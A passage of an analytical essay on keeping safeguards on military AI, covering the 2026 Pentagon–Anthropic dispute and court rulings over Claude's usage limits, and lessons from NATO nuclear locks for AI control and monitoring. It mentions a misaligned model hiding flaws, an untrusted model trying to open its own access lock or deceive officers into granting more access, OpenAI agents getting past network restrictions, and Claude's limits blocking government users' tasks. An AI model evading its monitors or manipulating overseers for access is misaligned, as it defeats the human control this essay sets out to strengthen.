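In May 2011 Jeffrey Bordin, an American army behavioural scientist, warned that such killings were a growing and systemic threat, after a study that included interviews with more than 600 Afghan soldiers and police. The coalition rejected the study's methods and conclusions. In April 2012 the Associated Press reported that the coalition was not disclosing attacks in which the Afghan only wounded or missed his target. Commanders took their strongest measures only after deaths rose sharply that summer.

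The attacks were hard to ignore. A death was certain and immediate, and witnesses usually knew who had fired. The victims belonged to the same force as the commanders who could change the rules, and the victims' families and parliaments wanted an explanation. In Gaza, by contrast, a mistaken approval would kill someone on the other side, and the reviewer's unit might never learn that it was a mistake.

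A government might find it hard to recognise harm by an AI model, even when its own side suffered it. If a convoy drove into an ambush on a route the model had planned, officers could blame bad luck, an enemy spy or an ordinary error. They might then underestimate how much risk loosening the safeguards adds. In the worked example, loosening actually raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.06. If officials believe the risk rises only to 0.02, the side with even odds will loosen whenever *D* is below 9.3, rather than only when it is below 1.38. Misjudging the risk can therefore weaken safeguards far more than desperation does.

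A ministry can make the danger more visible by counting near misses, which the coalition at first left out of its public reports. Whenever a reviewer stopped a harmful action, someone outside the unit using the model would record the action and what it would have caused. Officers would have to report these cases without first deciding whether the model had meant any harm. The record would also have to include the number of checks made, as with the red team's results.

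## Who has the power to remove a limit: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A record of near misses gives officials a reason to keep a safeguard, but the people who maintain the record may have no say in that decision. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who could remove two limits on military use of Anthropic's Claude models. The limits were in the company's terms of use, and the Pentagon wanted them removed.

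### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

The memorandum does not define alignment. If Hegseth meant the word as AI researchers use it, he was telling officials to accept some misalignment in AI systems for the sake of speed. But he also used "aligned" to describe policies that agree with one another, so he may have meant only that offices should not wait for full agreement. The technical meaning seems more likely in a document about AI. Either way, he did not estimate the risk or say when it would become too high, unless he did so in the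 classified annex.

His orders called for the Pentagon to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. In the earlier example of five red teams, 300 trials of one model would take all 30 days. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and told them to approach trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that was not in a statute, so one meeting could be enough to remove a safeguard that existed only as Pentagon policy.

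Hegseth also wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services. This order led to the break with Anthropic, although the two sides had begun arguing over that language in the autumn.

### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the government's use of Claude, mostly from undisputed evidence. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

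The Pentagon had tolerated these two limits. It had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude was added to GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make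 it supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, citing two laws. The finding relied on a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

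### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress had given the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) sole authority to review exclusions under one of the laws. Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it 2–1 on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049 (2026).

| | Section 3252 (enacted after a 2010 Senate report) | Section 4713 (enacted in 2018) |
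|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Finding set aside | Finding upheld |

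Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling covered Trump's and Hegseth's public orders as well as the formal finding.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, thought the broader wording of section 4713 covered Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude that can stop it from performing a task. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

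The two readings of the statutes are compatible, and the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. The courts disagree more about free speech. Lin concluded that Hegseth and Trump had made an example of a critic, whereas the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. This is partly because the courts were reviewing different things. Lin was reviewing the two public orders, which went far beyond military procurement and attacked the company's politics.

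In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it cannot rely on Hegseth's announcement to stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. Trump's order to the rest of the government remains blocked.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

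On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The law on what a supplier may refuse is therefore unsettled.

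### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military should not be subject to a supplier's veto. A headquarters may have built its planning around a model that then refuses a task during an operation, or whose supplier complains that the task breaches the contract. The commander has no time to argue, and soldiers may die before the dispute is settled. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

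Some evidence supported this fear. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One case, in 2025, involved users at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, who had the ordinary commercial model. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael said Anthropic had also proposed that officials call for permission whenever they needed an exception to a limit. Even if the company always agreed, a commander would have to wait for the answer.

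The argument is also about who should answer for a war, since voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

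Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may refuse uses it thinks unsafe or wrong. Anthropic has tested its model and may know better than the buyer where the model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A company that expects its product to kill the wrong people in such warfare has good reason not to sell it for that use. Amodei also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic's refusal differs from sabotage because the company stated it openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

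"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it may sound, because the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful. People under surveillance may never learn what the lawyers decided. A contractual limit gives a company outside the government a say, though the company is unelected.

The Pentagon's argument supports buying elsewhere and Anthropic's supports declining to sell, so an ordinary end to the contract would have met most of both. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The majority reasonably answered that Claude would still have been inside contractors' products, and that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to an inquiry into every use. That answer applies to military systems, but not to his announcement that contractors must stop all business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in statute.

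### Limits on use and safeguards against the model

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about limits on how people use a model. Trusted monitoring, untrusted monitoring and control evaluations are safeguards against the model itself, so their dispute is only indirect evidence about these safeguards.

According to Lin, Anthropic protects Claude by training it to behave well, monitoring the commercial version with a system that can sometimes intervene, and having customers agree to a usage policy. The two disputed limits were in the usage policy. They bound the Pentagon, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. On Claude Gov, the version for national security work, a monitor scored how risky each request seemed, but it could not stop any requests, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

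A government could adopt control protocols without accepting a usage policy, or the reverse. A monitor that looked only for disobedience would not flag an obedient model carrying out mass surveillance as ordered. No usage policy forbids planning fuel deliveries, but a misaligned model could hide a flaw in the plan. A ministry that insisted on "any lawful use" could still hold every irreversible action for review, so the Pentagon's demand did not in itself loosen any safeguard against misbehavior by Claude.

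The two kinds of limit overlap where a limit on use requires human involvement. If a model may not choose a target and fire without a person involved, someone has a chance to catch its mistake, whether the cause is a fault or a goal of the model's own. Anthropic's stated reason for that limit was reliability. A ministry that gave it up for flexibility would also lose some protection against the model, and would need to replace that protection.

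The Pentagon's position mixed the risk from the model with the risk from its supplier. In January Hegseth told officials to accept imperfect alignment, but in March Michael objected that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model of this kind. Its position is consistent if officials feared the supplier more than the model. But Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that when the appeals court heard the case in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable". Changing suppliers would not remove that problem, though monitoring the replacement might reduce it.

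The majority treated Anthropic much as AI control treats an untrusted model. It asked what the company could do and did not try to establish its motives. Lin wanted some specific reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its product. A ministry should not wait for such a reason before it monitors a model, because a model that hides its aims may never supply one. But a company has legal rights to speak and to answer accusations, so a court can reasonably ask for more evidence before the government excludes it.

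The majority's reading could also discourage suppliers from building in safeguards. Suppose a company sold the Pentagon a model with a monitor that halted suspicious actions. If the Pentagon later objected, it might argue that the company had manipulated the product to "deny" its function, and good motives would be no defence. No court has decided such a case, but a cautious supplier would still want the government to agree in writing to any safeguard that can stop the model, and to what happens when it does so at a bad moment.

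### The supplier as holder

Anthropic could refuse to sign away its limits but could not make them last, because the government could replace the company, compel it or punish it. Hegseth raised all three possibilities in the meeting on 24 February. According to a news article in the court record, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, dismissed it as "safety theater" in a message to staff.

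A supplier's influence depends on how hard it is to replace, as a protector's does in an alliance. Anthropic had some of this influence. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use its new Mythos model. Senior White House officials also discussed working with the company that month. Only weeks earlier, Trump had written that the government did not need Anthropic's technology.

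Hegseth's demand for speed could increase this dependence. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, but each new version brings whatever the company has trained into it. The majority made this point when it wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". A department that wants the latest model within 30 days gives its suppliers frequent opportunities to change what the model will do and has little time to detect those changes.

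The supplier is a poor choice to be in charge of a safeguard against the model. It cannot see what users ask or what the model does on classified systems, so it could not tell whether anyone was still reading the monitor's warnings. It also has a commercial reason to play down its model's faults. It can help most by sharing what it learned from training and testing the model, and a contract could require it to report any fault it discovers later.

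### The user and outside bodies

The Pentagon is much better placed than Anthropic to run a safeguard. It can see the model's work and stop it, and it already tests each new version of Claude before approving it. But the leaders who want speed also control the testers and can send the testers' rules to the Barrier Removal Board.

Even written procedures did little to slow Hegseth down. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a finding under section 3252. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing. The law also required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. Lin held that both the assessment and the letters broke the rules, but her ruling came almost six months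 later. Similarly, if a rule required two named officers to sign for a cyber operation, as in the earlier example, somebody would have to check that the right officers had signed.

Courts can act quickly. Lin temporarily blocked the government's orders on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The appeals court was more reluctant to interfere in wartime, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the finding under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". The court sped up the case, but the 180 days that the Pentagon had allowed for removing Claude would run out before it ruled.

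The courts also had a case to decide only because Anthropic had a reason to bring one: it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue. If a ministry stopped using a trusted monitor, no company would lose a contract, and the supplier might welcome the change. Soldiers and civilians would bear the added risk without knowing it, and officers who knew might be unable to speak publicly.

An outside body meant to protect a safeguard therefore cannot wait for a complaint. It needs to know whether the monitor is running, and it has to consent before anyone turns the monitor off. The user would still operate the monitor, since nobody else can see enough of the model's work. Congress could require this of the Pentagon by statute, and the Barrier Removal Board has no authority to waive statutes.

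## Limits built to be hard to remove: nuclear weapons shared with allies

A statute still has to be enforced where soldiers handle the equipment. In the late 1950s, American law barred the government from giving allies possession of nuclear weapons, but NATO's war plans relied on allied crews who could fire them within minutes. The United States first tried to satisfy both the law and the plans with guards and keys, and then with coded locks designed for use in a crisis.

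### Two keys

The Thor was a nuclear missile with a range of about 1,500 miles. According to the SAC Museum's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor*, it was operational at bases in England from June 1959 to August 1963. British crews ran the missiles and Americans controlled the warheads. The similar Jupiter missile went to Italy and Turkey. Both missiles had a dual-key arrangement, in which an American officer and an officer from the host country each had to turn a key before launch.

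A Defense Department history of nuclear custody, posted by the Nautilus Institute (2015), describes a simpler method used for slower weapons. With short-range rockets, an American custodian kept a small part that the warhead needed to explode, and inserted it only after an order to fire. Officials thought this would delay Thor and Jupiter missiles too long, so American control of those missiles depended on an agreement between governments and a custodian's power to prevent the launch.

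### Custody on paper

Congress oversaw these arrangements through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. When Congress revised the law in 1958, officials assured it that nuclear components would be kept apart from the aircraft and missiles that carried them. In January 1960, NATO's commander nevertheless decided to keep some allied aircraft on 15-minute alert with complete American weapons aboard. The practice began that July, and the committee learned of it only afterward.

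Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy disagreed about when American custody ended. Representative Chet Holifield thought it ended when an allied plane left the ground. Senator Clinton Anderson thought custody was shared once the weapon was attached to the plane. The Pentagon and the State Department thought the president could lawfully let the planes take off if an attack was imminent.

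Late in 1960 a group from the committee inspected 15 nuclear installations in eight countries. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin retells a story from the trip in a history of the locks, published on Columbia University's website, though the details are hazy. An armed plane stood on a runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

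The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, has published a State Department summary of the group's report. The summary repeatedly mentions the committee's worry about "fictional" custody. The law had stayed the same while practice moved away from it. A ministry could likewise keep a rule that people must approve a model's operations while its officers let the model start them before anyone has approved them.

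### The locks of 1962

President John F. Kennedy halted further deployments to allies until there were plans for locks, as the National Security Archive recounts. On 6 June 1962 he ordered them for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a paper by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

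- Stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon.
- Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
- Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a tense crisis or in combat.
- Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Existing precautions already achieved part of the first. The last would need weapons that destroyed themselves if tampered with, which engineers had not yet developed. Wiesner thought the available locks would still deter troops from using the weapons without authorisation.

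Most of the locks would open only when someone entered a preset number, which any level of command could hold. If a distant headquarters held it, troops could not use the weapons without an order, but if the American custodian at the base held it, the weapons would be as ready as before. Wiesner pointed out that the government could give the custodians the number whenever circumstances demanded.

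The committee had recommended the locks, but now thought Kennedy had gone too far by including weapons entirely in American hands. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, largely agreed. He accepted that locks were useful in some places, but said communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters with the code. The objection was serious, because the inspectors had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander.

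Lemnitzer was describing what specialists call the always/never problem. Nuclear weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never work otherwise. A measure that serves one demand often harms the other. For example, a lock makes unauthorised use less likely but adds a way for authorised use to fail. In their study of nuclear and cyber command, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians keep unusually close control.

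The military's resistance eased when commanders saw that locks would let them spread the weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, while still controlling their use. Wiesner had expected installation to finish by August 1964, but when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. According to Columbia University's page, the work took two more years.

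The Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no locks during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. If anyone had tried to do so, control would have depended on the commander obeying the order and acting in time.

### Permission in advance

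Presidents also worried that a surprise attack might kill them or cut them off from their forces. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers, describes how President Eisenhower authorised a few senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him. They could do so if, for example, the Soviet Union attacked the United States or major American forces abroad and there was no time or no way to reach him. The permission lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

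Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He expected only six or seven commanders to read them, and those commanders had to certify that they had shown the instructions to nobody else. The instructions did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks, so a commander whose troops were losing to a conventional invasion of West Germany could have started a nuclear war without exceeding his orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that the instructions apparently stayed in force under Kennedy and Johnson.

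Advance permission and coded locks conflict. As Feaver and Geers explain, a commander who must be able to act when all links to the president are down needs everything required to give a valid order, including any codes. That commander could also give an invalid order that looks valid to everyone below. Locks and advance permission can coexist if only a handful of senior commanders hold the codes. A lieutenant at a border post then cannot fire a weapon, but the president has to trust the senior commanders not to misuse the codes.

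### The disputed zeros

A code lock works only if its code stays secret. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the code that unlocked America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the Air Force replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

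Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. Under a manual dated June 1973, the code switches in the launch centre were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". That wording leaves open whether crews would have changed them in a war, but Blair noted that the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The checklist of March 1978 included that step. Blair also quoted the 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, on the need to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the unlocking code from them.

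Blair was a party to the dispute and chose the extracts. But the 1977 history supports his main point whatever the digits were, because a code kept in the launch centre could not stop the crew there. The Air Force's denial, as quoted, addresses only whether the digits were zeros.

The dispute does not show that the NATO locks failed. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) distinguishes a lock inside a nuclear weapon from a control on the missile that carries it, and Blair was describing a control on the missile. The zeros did not surprise Bellovin, since the Pentagon greatly feared that a fault would stop a launch. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that the Pentagon had also put off deciding whether to fit coded locks to Minuteman.

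Strategic Air Command made the 1977 change as part of a plan to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so the command planned to let one of the two officers on shift sleep. This relaxed a rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, so the command compensated by moving the code outside the launch centre. The military accepted the stronger lock because it could then relax a rule it found more burdensome. A ministry might win over its officers in the same way, by offering to drop routine reviews once a lock protects the most dangerous systems.

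### Whether AI safeguards can work like the locks

Three features probably helped the NATO locks last. People outside the unit held the code. The lock added little delay, because headquarters could send the code with the order to fire. And it worked even if the people at the base were disloyal or frightened. But this arrangement was never tested in war, so nobody ever had to decide during a Soviet advance whether to send the codes forward.

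AI safeguards are less able than nuclear locks to deny control to whoever holds the system. A unit can do little with a locked bomb, but anyone with enough computing power and a copy of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) can run the model. The monitor is usually separate software, so a faction that holds the weights can run the model without it.

The government could keep the weights in a data centre controlled by another ministry and allow the army only to send requests. The supplier could hold them instead, though Anthropic's experience suggests that a government can replace or punish a supplier that refuses it. Either way, the army would depend on a distant computer and a working link, so Lemnitzer's objection would apply here too. A commander who lost access could also turn to an open-weight model some months behind the best, whereas a unit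 in Germany could not have replaced a locked warhead with a slightly older, unlocked one.

The loss of time is harder to keep small because AI oversight applies to every task, while a nuclear code applies to one decision that a president may never make. If the ministry's model takes 50,000 actions a day and each check takes one minute, the checks take more than 800 hours a day. Locking access is closer to the nuclear case. For example, the model might have no credentials for an enemy power grid until someone outside the unit issued them for a named operation. If 30 operations a day needed this, at a minute each, it would take half an hour a day.

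But unlike a bomb, which does one thing after its release, a model keeps making choices after someone unlocks a network for it. That person has approved the operation without knowing every step, so the monitor still has to watch what the model does.

A reviewer who can approve an action with one click is in much the same position as the sentry on the runway. Credentials that the unit does not have are more like a lock, since a frightened officer cannot hand them over. Unlike a bomb, though, an untrusted model might try to open its own lock, either by looking for a fault in the access controls or by giving officers false reasons to request more access. OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions that their developers had set. A lock on a model therefore has to withstand both the people who use it and the model itself, and engineers have less experience building locks that do both.

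### Consent from two separate authorities

The dual-key missiles suggest one design, in which two authorities must agree before the model gets access to a dangerous system. How well this works depends on both kinds of mistake. Suppose a single authority wrongly approves 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and wrongly refuses or cannot answer 5 per cent of sound ones. If each authority's mistakes are independent of the others', the rates are:

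| Who must agree | Dangerous requests approved | Sound requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two | 1% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring two authorities stops most of the dangerous requests but nearly doubles the number of sound ones blocked. With a third authority in reserve, fewer dangerous requests get through and fewer sound ones are blocked than with one authority alone. This partly answers Lemnitzer's objection, because the loss of one headquarters would no longer block every request.

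It is difficult to make the people who must consent independent of one another. Two officers in the same headquarters read the same reports and fear the same defeat. If the model wrote those reports, a third officer who reads them adds little independent judgment. The British and American officers who held the Thor missile keys at least answered to different governments. A ministry could require consent from the operational command, another ministry and an official who reports to parliament, each with separate communications and some source of information other than the model. This would be too slow for routine actions, so it should apply only to giving the model new access and to irreversible actions.

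### Emergency suspensions that expire

Eisenhower's instructions set an end point, unlike the emergency exception in the Taiwan note, but commanders might have kept their authority past it. Feaver and Geers thought it would be difficult to return authority to civilians during a fast-moving crisis, even after communications came back. A credential that expires after 72 hours is better, because nobody has to take it back from a commander who wants to keep it.

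Renewals are the weak point. If officials renew a three-day suspension 80 per cent of the time, it will last 15 days on average, and if they renew it 95 per cent of the time, 60 days. The approving authority may barely notice the difference between the two rates. The ministry could make each renewal harder than the last, for example by requiring a minister's consent for the second and a parliamentary committee's for the third.

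Who can declare the emergency also matters. Under a 1956 agreement, any of several American commanders could declare a defence emergency, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission then had to hand over every finished weapon it still held. From March 1960, the order had to come from the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority, with a code word to prove it was genuine. The president and the commission's chairman also had to be told immediately. The Nautilus Institute's history shows that an emergency power can be tightened, but the military gave up little in this case because it already had custody of the weapons it had deployed.

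The ministry can also reduce its need for suspensions. Feaver and Geers argue that cyber attacks move so fast that some automatic response is inevitable, and that advance permission is easiest to justify for defence. A model could have standing permission to isolate an infected computer on the government's own network, but not to strike back. Isolating the wrong computer can also do harm, though people can usually reconnect it.

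When a suspension expires, any changes the model made during it remain. A model left unwatched on a military network for three days might have changed systems that the ministry still relies on. Reviewers should therefore examine the record of those days before the model regains even its ordinary access.

### A trusted fallback system

People find it easier to wait for permission if they can do something useful in the meantime. The congressional inspectors saw that NATO units equipped with small nuclear weapons might be overrun by conventional troops while waiting for permission to fire. The committee wanted stronger conventional forces, partly because these would let commanders hold out longer before they needed a nuclear weapon.

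For an AI model, the equivalent is a weaker trusted model and a staff who know how to work with it. If they can do 60 per cent of the untrusted model's work, the army loses two days' work instead of five when it halts that model for five days. An officer deciding whether to halt it then has much less to lose.

But a fallback system looks wasteful as long as the better one works. The committee complained that allies were using American nuclear support as an excuse to neglect their own armies. Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that NATO's central front needed at least about 30 divisions, and that the alliance had only recently passed 26. A ministry with an excellent model will be similarly tempted to let its fallback decay, so it should require staff to run real operations on the fallback regularly.

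The fallback would not match an enemy that used the strongest models, either. Lemnitzer likewise did not think conventional forces alone could defeat an opponent that also had nuclear weapons. But the fallback could still give a ministry enough time to find out what was wrong with its main model.

### Rigid rules and flexible ones

A sceptic could object that these designs only move the problem, because people under pressure get round rigid rules and make exceptions to flexible ones until the rules no longer restrain them. Both have happened with nuclear weapons. The 1958 assurance that weapons and aircraft would stay apart ruled out a 15-minute alert, but the military adopted one anyway. If Blair is right, Strategic Air Command similarly got round a code it did not want.

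Civilian custody of nuclear weapons ended through a series of exceptions. The Atomic Energy Commission gave up non-nuclear parts, then nuclear parts, then low-yield weapons and finally, in 1959, the deployed high-yield ones. At the 1962 hearing, Senator Wallace Bennett feared that local pressure would weaken the rules on weapons shared with allies in the same way, until little was left but "a paper".

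The objection is right that no rule can be safe from both dangers, but the locks handled them better than the earlier arrangements did. The lock was hard to remove, but who held the code could change within minutes. A president who wanted more readiness could send the codes forward without removing the lock, and could change them later. A ministry could copy this by fixing in law who may widen the model's access and when that access lapses, while leaving the level of access open to change. It should also limit suspensions, perhaps to a total of ten days in any three months, so that repeated small exceptions would eventually require a new decision by parliament.

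This would restrain officers more than it would restrain the cabinet. Kennedy's locks were not meant to stop a president, and ministers who control everyone whose consent is required can loosen the limits as they like. Ministers could bind themselves only by sharing the decision with someone they cannot dismiss, and that person would have to be reachable even at the worst point in the war.
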